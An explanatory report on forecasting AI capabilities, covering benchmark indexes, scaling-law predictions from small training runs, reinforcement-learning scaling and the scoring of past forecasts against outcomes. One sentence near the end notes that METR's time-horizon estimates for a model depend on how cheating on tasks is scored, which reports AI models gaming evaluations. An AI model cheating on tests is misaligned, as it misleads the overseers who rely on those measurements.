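Two inputs and two measures of ability give four combinations. One measure, the first principal component (PC-1), is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Earlier research found that PC-1 accounts for about 80% of that variation. The other measure is an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and pick the better one, and each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which models. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

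Splitting the forecast into two steps lets a forecaster use more data. The forecaster has to fit the line from the input to ability on the few frontier models, but can fit the curve from ability to score on every model, as long as weak and strong models follow the same curve.

To compare the methods, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest, which means predicting recent results using only earlier ones and measuring the error. They took 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The benchmarks covered skills such as mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses).

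| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For forecasts based on release date, using Elo as an intermediate measure reduced the error by about a quarter, and using PC-1 reduced it by about a third. But an intermediate measure did not always help, and forecasting from compute through Elo gave the worst result.

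Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date predicts scores well because it is a proxy for both growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. It works mainly for frontier models. When they predicted the scores of all models, including weak ones, release date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute.

The backtest supports using two steps, but it is weak evidence for ranking the best methods because it includes few frontier models and some of its test periods lasted only two months. The 1.3-point difference between PC-1 and Elo could easily be noise, and the results give little indication of how well either would perform a year ahead.

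For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, even though PC-1 had done slightly better. They chose Elo because nearly every public frontier model had a rating, while PC-1 requires each model's results on a whole set of benchmarks and developers no longer published the training compute of most frontier models. Elo ratings also don't saturate, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models have mastered all its benchmarks. However, an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. It also reflects which answers people prefer in conversation, which may be a poor guide to how well a model repairs software on its own.

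### How much elicitation changes the forecast

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well AI agents would do on SWE-Bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They ran 17 models with one simple scaffold, which provided a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench tasks with this scaffold, compared with 62% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

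Because the gap was so large, there are two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast uses only results from the simple scaffold, while the high-elicitation forecast also uses the best results from public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Low: score in January 2026 | High: score in January 2026 | Low: date of reaching 90% | High: date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
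| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The choice of test conditions moves the predicted date by almost two years on SWE-Bench Verified but only six months on Cybench, probably because people had put much less work into getting the best performance out of models on Cybench. If they did more of this work later, Cybench scores could rise faster than forecast without any change in the models.

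Each point on the high-elicitation line may come from a different scaffold, so the line combines progress in models with progress in the software around them, and extrapolating it assumes that both will continue. It suits a forecaster who wants to know the best score anyone will achieve. A company that plans to use a model with ordinary tools would do better with the low-elicitation line.

The forecast dates are also much less certain than they appear in the table. For the high-elicitation forecast on SWE-Bench Verified, the 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. Their best guess was December 2026, but they had scores for only eight models, and the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

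### Whether capability has a natural scale

According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope means faster progress. Critics of such indexes object that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, and that the spacing between models comes from the index's equation.

A little algebra makes the objection concrete. Replace capability C with a new number, K = e^C, and replace difficulty D with E = e^D. The equation becomes

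score = K^α / (K^α + E^α)

and every predicted score stays exactly the same. But if C rises steadily, K grows exponentially. No benchmark result can establish which of the two is the real measure of capability.

METR's time horizon and the ECI measure progress on different scales. If a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, and a model scoring 150 has a horizon of one hour, then models scoring 155, 160 and 165 have horizons of two, four and eight hours. The steps are equal on the index, but in hours the last step is four times the size of the first. The same models can therefore appear to progress steadily on a chart of the index and to accelerate on a chart of hours.

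The assumed shape of the curve also affects whether progress looks steady. On the S-curve in the worked example, a score that went from 50% to 75% to 90% at six-month intervals represented a constant rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well. On that line, the same scores represent a gain of 25 points followed by a gain of 15, which looks like a slowdown. Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one is often near the middle of another, where the two shapes are more alike. Some of the problem remains, because the method still assumes that every benchmark follows the same basic shape.

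The paper found that the frontier's rate of improvement rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI, using the ECI and data going back to December 2021, found a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year. A gradual speed-up could disappear on a different scale, but a sudden one is harder to explain this way, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. However, we can't reliably tell a sudden change from a gradual one with a small number of noisy frontier results.

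The benchmarks also changed at about the same time. More than half of the paper's benchmarks came out in April 2024 or later, and many of them test coding, mathematics or tasks with many steps, which suit reasoning models. The index may therefore have shifted towards what the new models do best just as they arrived. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024 according to Epoch AI. This gives some support for a real acceleration, but METR's suite joins separate sets of short and long tasks, so a similar distortion could affect it. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the spacing of METR's scale can be uneven. The two measures are less independent than they look, though real acceleration remains a plausible explanation.

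Even if the index's scale is accepted, a change in the pace of progress is hard to confirm quickly. In simulations with moderate noise, the paper's method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months when all models sped up. It also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average in simulations where the pace never changed, so an apparent acceleration is a reason to look for other evidence before changing a plan.

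The objection matters less for forecasts of benchmark scores, because the forecaster converts capability back into a percentage and the choice of units drops out. The scale still affects how the trend continues, since a straight line in C and a straight line in K give different predictions, but a backtest can show which has predicted better. Whether AI capability improved twice as fast can't be tested this way, so anyone who claims it did needs to name the measure, because another equally defensible measure may give a different answer.

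## Predicting a model's scores before it is trained

Before training a model, a developer can forecast its scores by training much smaller models in the same way and extrapolating from their results. This method uses the planned model's own data, design and training budget, unlike forecasts from public benchmark trends, which describe the whole industry.

Outsiders mostly can't make such forecasts because they don't know how the developer will train the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Developers sometimes share their forecasts privately, as Anthropic did when it showed METR predictions of a future model's metrics. University researchers study the method on open models and have produced much of the evidence on its reliability.

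### From computing power to loss, and from loss to accuracy

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is high when the model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. OpenAI described the relationship for GPT-4 with a scaling law, a formula that links performance to the resources used in training:

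L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, and the developer fits a, b and c to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The next step converts loss into accuracy on a benchmark, often with an S-curve:

accuracy = σ(k(m − L))

As in the capability index, m marks the 50% point and k is the slope. On multiple-choice tests the curve has to start at the score for random guessing, not at zero.

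Suppose a developer trains three small models and finds that their loss is L = 1.5 + C^(−0.15) and their accuracy is σ(8(1.9 − L)), where C is a model's compute divided by the smallest model's and σ is the logistic function. These numbers are invented.

| Training compute | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.21 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 31% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.75 | 77% |

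The second step can magnify a small error in the first. If the large model's loss turned out to be 1.80 instead of 1.75, the loss forecast would be wrong by only 3%, but accuracy would be 69% instead of 77%. The same error would change accuracy much less near the top or bottom of the S-curve.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on a body of internal code, using only models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of Python programming, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. For this it skipped the loss and fitted pass rates directly to compute:

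−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls the predictions very accurate but gives no numerical error. OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems in the benchmark, because small models solve such problems too rarely for it to estimate their pass rates. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published the graph for the third-easiest. The predictions for most of the other groups were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

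The average in this formula differs from an ordinary benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary score is 50%, but averaging the logarithms of the two success rates gives the equivalent of 30%. An accurate forecast of one therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the other.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

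*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model. The small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 arithmetic operations, and the large model used 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times as many as the largest small run. Meta measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on the benchmark, rather than its loss on general text. It fitted a line from compute to that measure, then an S-curve from the measure to accuracy. The forecast slightly underestimated the final result on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, but the paper's text doesn't state the size of the error.

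This was an easier test than the factor of 3,800 suggests. Meta also fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so the second step required much less extrapolation. The benchmark was also nearly saturated. The new model scored 96.9% after fine-tuning, and this near the maximum, even a poor forecast of the loss would cause only a small error in the predicted score.

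### When the fit fails

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend.

Lourie and colleagues got that percentage by checking whether scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it is not a success rate for developers' forecasts. They counted sudden jumps as irregular even when an S-curve would fit them, because such curves are hard to extrapolate. A developer can also decline to forecast a task on which its small models show no trend, though this leaves a serious gap if the task tests for a dangerous capability.

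Accuracy is harder to predict than loss partly because a small change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a small model assigns 30% probability to the correct option and 25% to the most tempting wrong one, a larger model might raise these to 40% and 45%. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it now picks the wrong option. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues for designing evaluations whose results developers can predict reliably from scale.

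Loss on general text is also an incomplete predictor of task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently on tasks. It adds that researchers had not tested earlier scaling laws of this kind on hard reasoning, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, where developers now most want forecasts.

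Changing the data or the test can invalidate a fit that had looked sound. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering task called CoQA. Among models with the same loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama did better, but among models with the same loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, one group's results showed a clean trend while the other's rose and fell. The groups had differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A developer that changes its data or test format between the small runs and the large one therefore needs to check the fit again.

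Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method compounds the errors of its steps, and that forecasters should go straight from compute to accuracy Q:

−log Q = A / C^α

They fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times that compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

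Krajewski and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. In this test, Krajewski's team kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing. They also extrapolated over a far shorter distance than OpenAI or Meta. The formula works well at short range under a stable training method, once the small models have begun to succeed.

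Until they do, there is no trend in accuracy to extrapolate. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address this by giving the small models help. They reveal part of a worked solution, either its opening or a random selection of its words, or let a stronger model influence each token that the small model writes. With enough help, even weak models score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. In its simplest form, their formula is

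accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help. The forecaster fits it to small models at many levels of help, then sets H to zero to predict the large model's unaided score.

The formula was tested on Delphi, an open series of models trained at twelve compute budgets. Using models trained with up to 10^20 operations, it predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times that compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard fit to the same models was off by 13 points, half the actual score, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

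These were backtests on finished models. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the help, and the 3-point result relied on a separate model that had the solutions in its prompt. Still, the comparison suggests that near-zero scores account for much of the difficulty of predicting performance on hard benchmarks, and that developers can reduce it.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

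Pre-training no longer determines most of what a frontier model can do. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and training reinforces behaviour that earns a reward, such as giving a correct answer. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1, so a forecast based only on pre-training can miss a large part of the final score.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, forecast the later part of a training run from its beginning. Their formula for the pass rate R is

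R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The pass rate starts at R₀ and levels off at A. At C_mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the rise is. With B at 2, close to the 2.01 that they fitted for their preferred method, a model has made 80% of the gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid.

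In the largest test, researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a training run, then extended the run to 100,000. The new results closely followed the forecast. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. From three repeat runs, the researchers estimated an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling A, the score at which the curve levels off. Developers need to consider the ceiling when choosing between training methods, because some methods that lead early have lower ceilings.

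The evidence covers a narrow case. The longest extrapolation was less than a factor of three, within the same run. Khatri and colleagues measured the fit on mathematics problems held out from the training set, so the test problems closely resembled the training problems. The forecasts also worked only for stable training methods, and some of the options they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours.

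In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the formula on different kinds of task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus coding. They fitted the formula to each run up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Scores averaged over many benchmarks were steadier than scores on any one of them.

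*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly, so those results could not show which to trust. After step 200, scores in the mathematics run kept rising as the simpler formula predicted, while the mixed run levelled off on several benchmarks and in its average score. The paper explains that a short run can't reliably reveal the ceiling because the curve bends only late in training. A developer that needs to predict the final score should therefore treat a ceiling estimated from a short run as a rough guess.

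The same paper found that pre-training loss predicts a model's score after reinforcement learning better than it predicts the score just before that stage. A developer could use this to connect the two forecasts, although the paper's runs mostly covered only the early part of the curve.

There is still little evidence on multi-step tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then used it to decide how to divide the training budget of a 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained with four times the compute of the largest fitted runs. The chosen division scored 4.0 to 8.4 points higher than the alternatives. This result supports using small runs to plan a large one, which is easier than predicting the large run's exact score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single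 trend that held throughout training in Craftax, a simulated environment, and concluded that scaling laws do not exist for every environment.

Developers may also want to know which problems a training run will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that the best predictor was another model already trained from the same starting point. For two starting models, the gains on individual problems in one run had median correlations of 0.50 and 0.33 with the gains in a run of a different type, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model itself. A developer with a history of training runs can therefore make better forecasts than one without.

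### Forecasts from checkpoints

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one to get another forecast of the finished model's scores. At the chip speeds Meta reported, Llama 3's pre-training would take about 67 days on 16,384 chips without interruptions. Meta could therefore test the halfway checkpoint about a month before pre-training ended, and before fine-tuning and safety tests.

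A forecast from a halfway checkpoint extrapolates across only one doubling of compute, compared with a factor of 1,000 or more from the small runs. In the invented example, a model on the fitted curve would score 73% at half its compute and 77% at the end. If the checkpoint scored 60%, the developer would know well before the end that the original forecast was probably too high or that something had gone wrong. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes such monitoring for a European language model. The developers tested checkpoints on separate machines while training continued, and found that falling scores usually indicated a problem in the data and seldom recovered.

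Checkpoints tend to understate what a fully trained model can do. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints from a run on 160 billion tokens with models whose whole training covered 20 or 40 billion. The checkpoints consistently scored lower at the same number of tokens, on both general tasks and mathematics. This is probably because developers make each update smaller towards the end of training, which helps the model settle, and a checkpoint has not been through that stage. A developer can run that stage early on a copy, as Meta did with a half-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to judge the value of new datasets.

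How a model's scores have changed so far also helps predict its later scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast later accuracy from earlier accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curve scaling laws.

Scores before fine-tuning can still be a poor guide to scores afterward. In *No Second Run* (2026), the average score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 between two sets of pre-training checkpoints, but rose from 66.22 to 66.83 between the same sets after fine-tuning. Both changes are small and could partly be noise. Even so, a developer who wants to forecast the finished model's scores should briefly fine-tune each important checkpoint before testing it.

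## How forecasts made months ahead turned out

Developers rarely publish a forecast of a model's scores before they train it, so outsiders can check little beyond public forecasts of the frontier. The first large batch of these could be checked at the end of 2025. It came from a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers with the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were not typical of the public.

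Two other sets of forecasts covered some of the same benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues published one in February 2025, and the AI Futures Project published the other in April 2025 as part of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the early part of that scenario.

| Source and date | Measure | Forecast | Interval | Outcome | Forecast was |
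|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | Held for 87% | 1.13 | Almost exact |
| Survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | Held for 77% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| Survey | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | Held for 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | Held for 86% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | Held for 70% | 82% | Too low |
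| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026, high elicitation | 87% | Dates only | 80.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026, low elicitation | 54% | Dates only | No matching test | Unknown |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench, January 2026, high elicitation | 66% | Dates only | 82% | Too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench, January 2026, low elicitation | 0.73 | Dates only | 1.13 | Too low |
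| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | None | 74.5% | Too high |

For the survey, the interval column gives the share of respondents' own 80% intervals that contained the outcome. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the human expert baseline is 1. OSWorld tests AI systems on simple desktop tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

The survey's forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and others thought developers would hesitate to report high scores on a hacking test because the scores would bring scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected developers to tune their models to a benchmark they liked to advertise, and their forecasts were too high. Epoch AI found that 87% of the benchmark's problems had been solved by at least one model in its own runs, so a forecast of 88% required a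 single model to do slightly better than all those models combined.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, which proved right for Cybench and RE-Bench but not for SWE-Bench Verified at high elicitation. Checking their low-elicitation forecast of 54% on that benchmark would require running the same simple scaffold on the models of January 2026. The RE-Bench comparison is also loose, because the forecast came from runs with little elicitation on the full benchmark, while the score of 1.13 is from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Their best guess for when a model would match the expert baseline was December 2026, about a year too late.

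### How to score a forecast

For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as a time horizon, a miss of ten hours can be large or trivial. If the forecast was 10 hours and the result is 20, the forecaster missed a whole doubling. If the forecast was 100 and the result is 110, the miss is a seventh of a doubling. Forecasters therefore measure the error on a logarithmic scale:

error in doublings = log₂(outcome / forecast)

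A positive error means that the forecast was too low. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the error in months.

Percentage scores need a different scale, because points are harder to gain near 0% and 100%. On the S-curves that forecasters fit to benchmarks, equal gains in capability produce equal changes in the log-odds, so it makes sense to measure the error there:

error = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(f / (1 − f))

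Here s is the actual score and f is the forecast. The survey's forecasts were off by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 13 on OSWorld, but the two errors are nearly the same size in log-odds, at −0.55 and +0.57. The Cybench error is larger, at +1.03.

If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of them will contain the outcome. Across the survey's five benchmarks, the average was 81%. This amounts to five tests of calibration rather than several hundred, because the 127 to 149 people who gave valid intervals for each benchmark were all forecasting the same result. If one unexpected model had doubled the Cybench score, most of the intervals for that benchmark would have missed together.

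Coverage also doesn't measure whether an interval is narrow enough to use. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for when AI would reach the RE-Bench expert baseline was nearly eight years wide. It contained the outcome, but would have contained almost any outcome a planner might have worried about.

For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The survey's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from its models in several areas. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always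 answering 50%. Three questions can't establish much, but the result contrasts noticeably with the benchmark forecasts.

The last step is to compare a forecast with simple baselines, usually no change and a continuation of last year's trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, a mix of domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat either baseline. The median forecast did much better than the typical individual and perhaps slightly better than no change, but there was no sign that it beat the trend.

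Many of those 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Sempere warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that this baseline does well until something changes. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always says 0% will usually have a better record than someone who says 2%, until the disaster happens. On AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change is easy to beat. On Cybench it would have been wrong by 47 points, compared with the survey's 20. Extending a trend would be a fairer baseline, but Cybench and FrontierMath were only months old when the survey opened, so there was hardly any trend to use.

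An outdated starting figure can introduce error before forecasters make any judgement. The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, an error of 0.9 doublings. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

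### Forecasts that were too fast

Early in 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that the 50% time horizon might plausibly reach eight hours by August, but even in January 2026 the longest METR had measured was about five hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. Progress had sped up in 2025, with the time horizon doubling in around 135 days compared with 185 the year before, but he had allowed for a larger speed-up. Although GPT-5's release prompted the post, he told a reader that most of the update came from other evidence.

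His replacement forecast seems to have erred in the opposite direction. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. That implies a horizon of about 2.2 hours in August 2025 and 4.7 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, published that February, was 12 hours, 1.3 doublings above the forecast. But METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, and that change alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the forecast by the same percentage gives 7.3 hours and cuts the error nearly in half, to 0.7 doublings. The rest could be noise, since 7.3 hours is within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

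*AI 2027* also predicted faster change than occurred on most of its measures. AI Futures Project estimates that its quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified reaching 85% by the middle of the year, but it rose only from 72% to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading developer three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the project now estimates a lead of no more than two months among the top American companies.

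The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category to stop them dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time-horizon result depends on which curve is used for comparison. Progress in METR's 80% horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the project had shared, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph in April 2025, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast, while 1.04 is better evidence about the model.

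The project's predicted dates for when AI will automate coding and research moved later over 2025. By the time of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they had moved slightly earlier again.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 more often look too low, although several have not yet come due. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published her forecasts in January and revisited them in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters, and sometimes members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one from the following spring. The table adds Greenblatt's implied forecast and an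 estimate of Mythos Preview's horizon from Forecasting AI Futures.

| Source and date | Measure | Forecast | Interval | Outcome so far | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, August 2025 | 50% horizon, February 2026 | 7.3 hours (implied) | None | 12 hours (5–66) | Probably too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute, November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, best score in 2026 | 14% | None for 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
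| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 15–40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | At least 16 hours by May | Unsettled |
| Forecasting AI Futures, spring 2026 | Mythos Preview's 50% horizon | 87 hours | None | At least 16 hours | Possibly too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | None | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Public too low, others probably |

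Cotra forecast 24 hours because the old trend pointed to a little under 20 and progress might have sped up. In February, Opus 4.6 came in at about 12 hours, so her forecast left room for only one more doubling in almost eleven months. Only seven weeks after making the forecast, she called it much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. That revision doesn't show whether the original forecast was wrong, though it is the main reason the forecast is seen as a clear miss.

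The revision looks sensible, but it depends on one very uncertain measurement. Starting from 12 hours in February, a seven-month doubling time gives 35 hours by the end of the year, and a four-month doubling time gives 78. If the true starting point was the 7 hours that METR got from its private tasks, the seven-month doubling time gives 21 hours, and the January forecast looks fine. Later results don't settle the matter, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of 24 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR has since moved to new tasks.

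The estimate of 87 hours for Mythos Preview started from Anthropic's own version of the capability index. By Anthropic's figures, the model represented about 8.6 months of progress at the earlier pace. If the horizon doubles every three months, that is 2.9 doublings, which would raise it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with both 17 and 87 hours.

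Mythos Preview's 50% horizon can be roughly estimated in two ways. METR measured its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If its success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its 50% horizon would be about 34 hours. The second estimate uses the index score, which rose by about 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At Epoch AI's rate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, that gives 36 hours, if the rate holds for Anthropic's version of the index. Neither figure is a measurement, but together they suggest that 87 hours was more than twice the actual horizon.

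The panel's forecasts for the 80% horizon are easier to explain, because they almost exactly match the slow trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. At that rate it would grow to 3.4 hours, the experts' median forecast, by the end of December. A four-month doubling time would give 6.4 hours. METR's Mythos Preview result appeared before the survey closed and put the frontier within half an hour of both specialist medians, with more than seven months left until the end of December. The experts expected even slower progress towards an 80% horizon of eight hours. Their median date was 2030, while the seven-month trend would get there in late 2027.

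On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast. But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had each solved one. With so few problems, the sampling error is about 24 points either way. Forecasters were also predicting the best score, so they should have allowed for the fact that every new model and problem set adds another chance of a lucky result.

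Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific feats, five of which she thought 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five 20% likely. If she was well calibrated, about five would come true. Planned Obsolescence (2026), her newsletter, reviewed them on 13 August. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game at roughly a ten-year-old's level, achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and probably produced a passable visual novel. The forecast that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch had come true in spirit, but nobody had seen an AI plan a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count of three or four after seven months is closer to her original forecast than that estimate implies.

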